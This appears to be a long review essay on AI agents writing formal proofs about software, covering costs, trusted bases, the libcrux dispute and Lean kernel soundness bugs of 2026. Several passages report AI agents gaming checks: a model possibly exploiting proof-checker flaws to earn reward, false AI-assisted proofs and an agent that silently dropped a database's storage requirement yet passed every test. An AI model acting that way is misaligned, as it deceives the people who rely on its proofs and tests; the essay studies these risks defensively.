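Agents can also write the specifications that new features need. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow from GitHub Next in which agents study a codebase, decide what to specify, and prove theorems about it in Lean with almost no human work. On three real codebases, the agents proved over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of the workflow's value than the number of theorems. Agents that choose their own theorems can choose easy ones, so the number doesn't show how much of the software's behaviour they cover.

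*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It verifies xv6, a small operating system, using many Claude Code agents that work in parallel, each on its own copy of the project. The agents may change specifications as well as proofs, but all their work has to support a single theorem about the whole kernel. If an agent gets a function's specification wrong in a way that conflicts with another part of the kernel, Rocq rejects the proof of that theorem. People therefore don't have to trust most of the specifications or read most of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq, but they still have to check that the theorem is the right one.

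The kernel is also a harder target than most benchmark programs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for proof-writing models consist almost entirely of sequential programs. They leave out concurrency and shared memory, which cause much of the difficulty in real systems.

### Verifying part of a blockchain

Category Labs, the company that develops the Monad blockchain, gives a more detailed account of what such work requires and finds. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before running them. When they accept a transaction, they have only the sender's balance from a few blocks earlier. If the sender has since spent the money, the transaction can't pay its fee, and as of June 2026 that would halt the chain. Monad therefore reserves up to 10 units of its currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions.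 The main property to prove was that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs.

Proving this about a model of the design took four person-weeks in July 2025. People wrote the proof by hand because AI agents were still poor at Rocq. Category Labs now expects agents could do over 95% of the work and cut the time to less than a week, but it has not repeated the proof to check.

The proof exposed a flaw before anyone had written the code. The draft design checked only the sender's balance, but a transaction can also trigger a program that empties someone else's account. In June 2026, Category Labs gave the same draft to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed this flaw but found another, perhaps subtler one.

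A later draft let users change the size of their reserve, and it would have accepted some transactions that users couldn't pay for. Claude Opus 4.6 missed this flaw when asked to review the draft, but found it when asked to attempt a proof. Three months later, Opus 4.8 found it by review alone. Category Labs warns that its trials are too few to support firm conclusions, and that the newer models' training data may include material from the earlier proofs.

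Even with the design proved, the C++ code had a bug. A feature added shortly before had changed how the program read balances while it ran transactions in parallel, and the code that checked the reserve didn't allow for this. One computer on the test network crashed. Category Labs has since proved that the C++ function matches the model, and that proof would have caught the bug.

Opus 4.8 couldn't find this bug from the code and the design document. Given the function's formal specification, it first produced a false proof sketch, then found the bug when asked for a counterexample. Writing a specification and searching for counterexamples is also much quicker than proving that the code meets the specification. In Category Labs' experience, agents often need days for a proof and sometimes spend days trying to prove a false property.

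The fee guarantee still has gaps. The proof assumes seven properties of the engine that runs transactions, and nobody has yet verified the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept.

### Larger proofs from autumn 2026

Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which Anthropic published in October, are far larger. Like *lf-lean*, the project avoided writing a new specification for each program. The libraries already came with small fuzz-test programs, which Claude turned into statements about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. They hold for a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

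OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

Other projects have proved more demanding properties than that a program doesn't crash. Tan's system had made little progress on a cryptographic library used by the messaging app Signal. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The proof is over three million lines of Lean.

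*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86. x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V processors and harder to model. Frontier models worked on the proof with guidance from human experts.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Many of the companies that build proof-writing models started with mathematics and expect the skill to carry over to software. In March 2026, Von Hippel, Dougherty and their co-authors gave three reasons to doubt that it will.

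Mathematical theorems usually have short statements, but proving them can take deep and unexpected ideas. Most steps in a software proof are elementary, such as checking each case in turn. Software proofs are difficult because the statement refers to a formal version of the whole codebase, which gives a model an enormous amount of material to keep track of.

Mathematicians can also build on shared definitions. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, holds over 200,000 theorems, but the definitions in a piece of software often exist nowhere else.

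Finally, a mathematical theorem needs proving only once, so people can wait weeks for a proof. Software developers, however, often change their specifications, and each change can break existing proofs. A tool that takes days to repair them would delay development, even if it cost little. A June talk from Lean (2026) describes the same problem in older solver-based tools, where minor edits to the code could break a proof.

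Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, takes the opposite view. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, he argues that verifying software is mathematics, because the same reasoning serves abstract algebra and cryptographic code. This view favours a tool built for both, but recent proofs weaken the argument from size. One mathematician and an AI agent formalised the prime number theorem in three weeks, in 25,000 lines of Lean, whereas an earlier formalisation took dozens of people more than a year. Von Hippel, Dougherty and their co-authors concede that an AI-completed proof about sphere packing ran to hundreds of thousands of lines, so mathematicians may face the same problems of scale. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

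The software proofs are better evidence. Agents have now written millions of lines of proof about an operating system, a messaging protocol and compiled libraries, so size alone no longer rules out verifying a program. New definitions also matter less when many programs can share one model of the processor, as in Anthropic's project. It is unclear whether training on mathematics made these proofs possible, because general-purpose models also learn from code.

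The objection about change is the least tested. In one favourable case, at Category Labs, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, adapted the old model to allow adjustable reserves and proved the fee property again almost automatically. That was only one change to one model, so a fairer test would follow a codebase through months of ordinary edits and record how long it took to update the proofs.

### Databases, web applications and other ordinary software

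Researchers tend to verify cryptography, controllers and chips, partly because it is fairly clear what these should do. For example, decrypting an encrypted message must return the original, and a controller must keep a machine within known limits. These systems also depend on little outside themselves.

An online shop, by contrast, might have web pages, a server, a database, a payment service and a logging service, each with its own behaviour. Suppose the specification requires the shop to charge each customer exactly once per order. If the payment service doesn't reply, the shop's software can't determine whether the charge went through. Retrying is safe only if the service ignores duplicate requests. The shop's developers can't prove that about another company's code, so they have to assume it, and the assumption may become false when that company updates its service.

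Many requirements for ordinary software are also hard to state at all. Von Hippel, Dougherty and their colleagues ask what the formula would be for a notes app or a video-calling service. They estimate that such programs are a couple of orders of magnitude harder to verify than a nuclear reactor's controller, though they haven't measured this. One compromise they consider is to fully specify only certain parts, such as those that handle card data, and leave the interface to the model. But they note that even interface design can create security problems.

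Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) gives an idea of what current tools can do. RealWorld is a standard practice project, a blogging site with official test suites. The Lean version has a server, a database and web pages, and it passes the tests. But most of it is ordinary engineering, with proofs of only a few properties. Its developer calls it "partly" correct by construction and "somewhat" ready for production.

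Databases may be a more promising target because they often have clearer requirements. In *GenDB-V* (2026), agents write the storage and query code of a database system in a safe subset of Rust, along with proofs that Verus checks. A fixed entry point contains the specification they have to prove and calls their code. This stops an agent from weakening the specification, adding assumptions about the input or proving something about a function that never runs. The compiler removes the proofs, so they don't slow the database down.

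*Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The database still passed every test. A proof would have caught this only if the specification required the data to be stored.

### Who pays for proofs

Proofs have been rare because they are expensive. Theorem calculates that landmark projects such as the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler produced a median of 2,558 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, a 100,000-line program would take about 39 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) therefore argues in *Prediction* that, for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for proofs.

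Models have reduced the labour of writing proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 proved VeriContest's theorems for a median of $1.20 each, but those were small programs with specifications already written, so the price is a poor guide to the cost for a web application. Cheap proofs also don't change who suffers from a bug, and a small startup that may not exist in a year has little reason to spend even modest sums on preventing a later break-in.

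Advocates claim that formal specifications also make development faster. Von Hippel, Dougherty and their co-authors see a specification as an unambiguous plan that a developer could split into smaller ones, each handed to a separate agent. Each agent would get immediate feedback from the verifier when its code is wrong. A specification with a proof also works as documentation that can't go out of date unnoticed. De Moura expects time savings wherever correctness matters, for example in aviation and medical devices, where qualifying software for use can take years.

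Two projects are consistent with the claim. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions directed a small group of agents for five weeks. The agents produced application code, a verified compiler and a processor design that was sent for manufacture. No person reviewed the proofs, and Hickey considers machine checking essential to working at this speed. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how ten agents built a small programming language, with 52 theorems about it, in a weekend. De Moura wrote none of the code.

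Neither project had a comparison group that built the same thing without proofs, so they show that verified work can be fast, not that verification made it faster. Category Labs' agents could take days over a proof, but the work also produced a simpler fee design, with definitions and proofs less than half as long. The company hasn't adopted that design, partly because it came too late in the preparations for launch. The most direct test of whether verification speeds up development would be to have the same agents build the same features with and without formal specifications, and measure the time until the code worked.

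Developers may also benefit before any proof is complete. Tolmach and Klaus point out that they can use a formal model as a reference for generating code, for fuzzing and for checking that an update hasn't changed a program's behaviour. This fits Category Labs' finding that a specification alone was enough to expose the C++ bug.

### ARIA's and Galois's programmes

Public money can pay for tools that no single developer has reason to build. The largest programme described here is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI can do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

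*Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (Ammann, May 2026), gives two reasons for changing course. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building verification tools. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The tooling work has four parts:

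- **Theory:** a common language for describing systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, with a precise meaning and rules for combining models.
- **Infrastructure:** a store for programs, specifications and proofs that many agents can use at once. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and recheck only what a change affects.
- **Interaction:** ways for people to write and review specifications, with tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions.
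- **Social questions:** how the people affected can have a say in which risks a specification accepts, and how a regulator can tell that a company's proof is about the system it actually runs.

The infrastructure work most directly addresses the problem of constant change. But the large proofs of autumn 2026 used existing proof assistants, so proof size alone is a weaker reason to build a new system than it was when Ammann wrote the thesis. The stronger reason is that the new store might cut the days agents now spend on a proof.

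A separate branch funds applications, with the aim of moving from small examples to software that people maintain, change and attack. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack tests on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The tools will be open source or permissively licensed by default. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has yet to work out who will maintain the tools afterwards.

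*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal methods company Galois, sets out a similar agenda. It argues that defenders can't win by fixing bugs one at a time, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Galois proposes to *measure* how well AI systems verify software, *hone* today's scattered tools into a toolchain that works across programming languages, and use it to *protect* critical systems, including the infrastructure that AI runs on. Galois sells this kind of work and stands to gain from the plan, but measuring first would at least show where the tools fail.

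Galois is developing Metron, a set of benchmarks funded by ARIA, with Kestrel Institute and Kry10. Metron is designed to test AI on code at several levels of detail and to include difficulties that smaller benchmarks miss, such as concurrency and interactions with the operating system.

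## What a proof leaves unchecked

A proof that the file server never opens a file outside its folder is about a model of the server's code, not the running machine that visitors use. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold for that machine. It includes any assumptions in the proof, the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime (support code, such as memory management, that every program in the language relies on), the unproved code around the proved part, and the hardware. A specification that is too weak can make a proof worthless, but an error in the trusted base can undermine even a proof of the right specification.

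### Failures at each layer

Proofs rest on *axioms*, statements that the checker accepts without proof. A few belong to the logic itself, and developers add others as shortcuts. For example, a developer who can't prove what a processor instruction does may declare it as an axiom. If the declaration is wrong, everything that depends on it may be wrong too. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports a case of this in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. A wrong specification of multiplication made some of the library's proofs *unsound*, meaning they could support false conclusions.

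The software that checks a proof can also be wrong. Dafny and Verus rely on an SMT solver, which can have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a solver often used to verify zero-knowledge programs, which prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. The error could have invalidated those verifications. Lean users need to trust only a small kernel, but that kernel had several serious flaws in the summer of 2026.

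Some projects also translate a program before proving anything about it. Cryspen's tool hax, for example, converts Rust into F*, a language designed for proofs. If the translation changes the program's behavior, a property proved of the F* version may not hold for the original. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax's 35 transformation phases and identifies three kinds of gap between the Rust program and its F* version.

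A compiler then turns the source code into machine instructions. Even if it preserves every result, it can change how long the program takes. Cryptographers write code whose running time doesn't depend on secret values, so that timing doesn't reveal them. Optimizing compilers can undo this, as Bhargavan (2026) explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Cryspen, where Bhargavan works, doesn't prove that its compiled programs are free of such leaks.

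Proofs about machine instructions, such as those Anthropic published for 123 libraries, remove the compiler from the trusted base. They still assume that the processor matches its model and that memory keeps what the program stores. The Rowhammer attack breaks the second assumption by repeatedly reading one row of memory cells, which can flip bits in neighbouring rows. This gives an attacker roughly the power that Dullien's analysis of the password server allowed for.

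### lean-zip

In early 2026, ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved properties of the new version, lean-zip. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the result with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems is, in simplified notation:

for all data and every compression level: if the data is smaller than 1 GB, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

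This covers every file a user might compress, but not a file that an attacker wrote by hand and that `compress` would never produce.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip in April. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, because it might have given up if it learned that the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering compression, decompression and the handling of several archive formats. It also wrote 48 attack files based on known kinds of zlib vulnerability.

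In nearly 106 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime. When a program requested an extremely large array, the size calculation overflowed, so the runtime reserved far too little memory and then wrote past the end of it. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 released up to then, so it affected other Lean programs too.

The agent also found a denial-of-service vulnerability in lean-zip's archive reader. The code used the size listed in an archive for its contents without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the listed size first. The agents that built lean-zip had proved no theorems about its archive reader.

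The clean result for the application code is due at least as much to the language as to the proofs, because Lean is memory-safe and even an unproved Lean program should have few memory errors of its own. The location of the two flaws is more informative, and it is consistent with a 2011 study in which researchers tested CompCert, the verified C compiler, with the random testing tool Csmith. They found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

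### The dispute over libcrux

Signal uses libcrux to protect against future quantum computers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* reported vulnerabilities in a library that Cryspen advertised as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance". By June, Kobeissi of Symbolic Software had documented 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library.

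Nine of the bugs were in unverified code. One confused the order of bytes on some platforms and caused real decryption failures in Signal's protocol. Another left out a mandatory check during key exchange. A third let a counter overflow, so the program could encrypt two messages with the same number, which it must use only once.

A week after the first critique, Bhargavan replied that the proofs had only ever covered some modules, which Cryspen's code repositories list. Bugs in the remaining code are normal, Bhargavan wrote, and call for ordinary review and testing. HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux, supports this view. It has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified support code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the support code, which is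 little more than 1% of the total.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi disagreed the same day in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). The other four of the 13 flaws are in verified specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof in the code for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on a key. The fourth flaw is the multiplication error in the code for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures.

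Both claims could be partly true, because a specification can contain an error while the running code is correct. But if correct code contradicts its specification, no complete proof can show that the code meets it, so the error can survive only if the code shares it or somebody assumed part of the proof. The second explanation is plausible here. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which is harshly critical of Cryspen, says that 58.4% of the ML-KEM code has checked proofs, and that none of the code in the version optimised for the ARM processors in phones does.

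Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, so they aren't limited to Cryspen. The two projects differ in how they document what their proofs cover and how consistently they rerun the proofs. Cryspen began revising its documentation the same week Bhargavan replied.

### Lean's advice on untrusted proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes *honest* proofs, which may contain mistakes, from *malicious* ones, which try to mislead. The Lean team puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This would include most of a three-million-line proof such as the one about Signal's protocol. The team recommends increasingly strict checks:

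1. **Check marks in the editor.** Two blue ticks beside a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of it. This catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in the tools that write them.
2. **A list of axioms.** Lean can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Only three standard ones should appear. Any others point to a gap, an extra assumption or a calculation that Lean's compiler carried out.
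3. **A second pass through the kernel.** A tool called lean4checker reads the stored proofs and has the kernel check them again. This catches theorems that somebody added to Lean's records without a check.
4. **Comparator.** This separate tool judges a proof against a statement that the user wrote in advance.

The first three aren't enough against a determined attacker, because Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them. A malicious file could change what the notation in a theorem means, or take over the computer and falsify the results of any later check.

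Comparator prevents this by keeping the untrusted code away from the final check. The user writes a *challenge* file that contains the theorem with a gap for the proof, and someone else supplies a solution. Comparator builds the solution in an isolated sandbox and exports the result as plain data that can't run anything. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the theorem and all the definitions it depends on match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

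For possibly malicious proofs, the Lean team says to always add the `--paranoid` option, which has several kernels check the same data. Lean now ships with its official kernel and four others: nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust; lean4lean, which *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes as partly verified; and con-leche and con-ron, which are verified. Work on verifying lean4lean has already exposed a flaw in Lean. As recently as July, nanoda was optional and users had to install it themselves, according to Lean's *Comparator*.

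Strict checks take time, so some services use faster, less strict ones. The company Axiom offers a fast proof checker, *verify_proof*, that relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly. Axiom acknowledges that a creative adversary can fool the checker and directs users with untrusted code to isolated checkers.

Even with comparator, the user has to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that the kernels don't all share a flaw. The challenge also has to mean what the user thinks it means.

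### The false proofs of summer 2026

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove for nearly a century. The disproof, which Kumar had produced with the help of AI, was false. It exploited a *soundness bug*, a flaw that lets a checker accept a false proof. Once a checker accepts one contradiction, a prover can derive any theorem from it, including that an insecure program is secure.

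Lean's kernel had failed to check part of certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team had a fix within an hour, according to extracts from its report that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), published in the Lean Language Reference the same day, warns that the bug could get past comparator.

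The disproof had also passed a second kernel, nanoda, which didn't share the official kernel's bug but had an unrelated one. The disproof used both bugs. Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Kumar's company uses Candle, a rival checker with a correctness proof, and the disproof helped to publicise its launch.

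This was one of several flaws that came to light that summer:

| Fixed | Type of flaw | Found by | Safeguard that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel accepted a definition with a stray variable | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 28 July | Kernel skipped a check on nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | Up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | Kernel failed to recognise some logical statements | – | A second kernel, such as nanoda |
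| 21 August | Kernel's answer depended on the order of earlier queries | OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel skipped a check when it couldn't settle a type | OpenAI, with internal models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | Overflowing counter in the runtime corrupted memory | OpenAI, with internal models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |
| 14 September | Compiled code disagreed with its logical definition | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | The list of axioms |

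The first flaw mattered little in practice. As the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out, an attacker could use it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who can do that has simpler ways to cheat.

After the Collatz episode, the developers reviewed the kernel more broadly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 kernel changes, five of which fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs affected people who used comparator with only the official kernel.

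Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three flaws that the team fixed on 21 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also addresses bugs in GMP, an external library that Lean uses to calculate with large numbers. Older versions of GMP could make Lean give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's official Linux releases had included one of those versions.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three of Selsam's false proofs needed deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten developers who check only their own honest work. The release also includes the team's new defensive checks, such as having the kernel check some rules that it generates itself and previously accepted without checking.

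The September flaw came from compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text-handling function whose compiled code returned a different result from its definition in Lean's logic. Lean lets a proof use the result of a compiled calculation, so the mismatch made it possible to prove a contradiction and, from that, Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor displayed its blue ticks, but the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code. The Lean team merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days.

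### Can a checker resist a prover that cheats?

Von Hippel and Dougherty had argued before that summer that proof assistants aren't robust against adversaries. The designers of these tools assumed honest users who want their mistakes caught. An AI model trained to get proofs accepted may learn to look for gaps in the checker, much as models exploit a flawed security reward. Lean's flexible notation and its ability to run code give such a model many places to look.

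They also point out that other proof assistants have had the same problem. When they wrote, Agda's developers had recorded 83 issues under the label "false", nine of them still open. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel* says that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and doesn't rule out another "monstrous" one.

De Moura puts more weight on Lean's design. The kernel is small, its code is open, and anyone can export a proof and check it with another kernel. If two kernels disagree, at least one has a bug. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, plans to make these checks routine for every user and to work with AI researchers who have access to unreleased models.

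Each attack can also become a permanent test. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where Lean compares proof checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026, some of them variants of the same program. The test set included 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all of them, while some of the less mature checkers accepted at least one. A perfect score shows that a kernel resists known kinds of attack, but the kernel may still have undiscovered flaws.

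The summer's evidence supports both positions, because von Hippel and Dougherty describe how vulnerable the tools are and de Moura describes how they improve. A false proof got past the recommended checks in July, and models found new flaws within weeks. But each false proof in the table would have failed at least one safeguard that already existed, provided that nanoda was up to date and the Lean team is right about lean4lean.

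That margin was thinner than you'd expect from the number of kernels, because the kernels aren't fully independent. Lean4lean copied its handling of nested data types from the official kernel and so inherited the Collatz flaw. Nanoda's developer wrote separate code but made one of the same mistakes as the official team. Lean4lean also runs on Lean's runtime, so even a complete proof of its logic wouldn't rule out memory corruption there.

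In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, published in September, Max, who works on formal methods and security, predicts that a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. Two people in the field have bet $256 on this prediction. To count, the proof has to pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers have to examine it without anyone finding the flaw for 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement. The Collatz disproof would not have met these terms, because reviewers who looked at it could see the cheat.

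Max's main reason is that AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean proofs, and such training tends to produce models that cheat. Max adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the flaws it found in Lean or whether a model discovered some of them while trying to earn a reward.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean extensions at the Mathlib Initiative, expects more soundness bugs and more cheating but thinks experts will notice. Every proof that passes comparator leaves an exported file, which can't run code and which experts can examine in many ways. For example, if someone writes the faulty data type from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean's normal behaviour is also distinctive enough that a text search often finds it.

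Thomas worries more about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since a model can write 100 million lines. This risk applies more to software verification than to most mathematics. Experts are also drawn to a surprising theorem, but may never look at a proof that one more library is safe. Even if Thomas wins the bet, a false proof about ordinary software could therefore go unnoticed for longer. The software's users can at least keep the exported proof file and recheck it with each new kernel.
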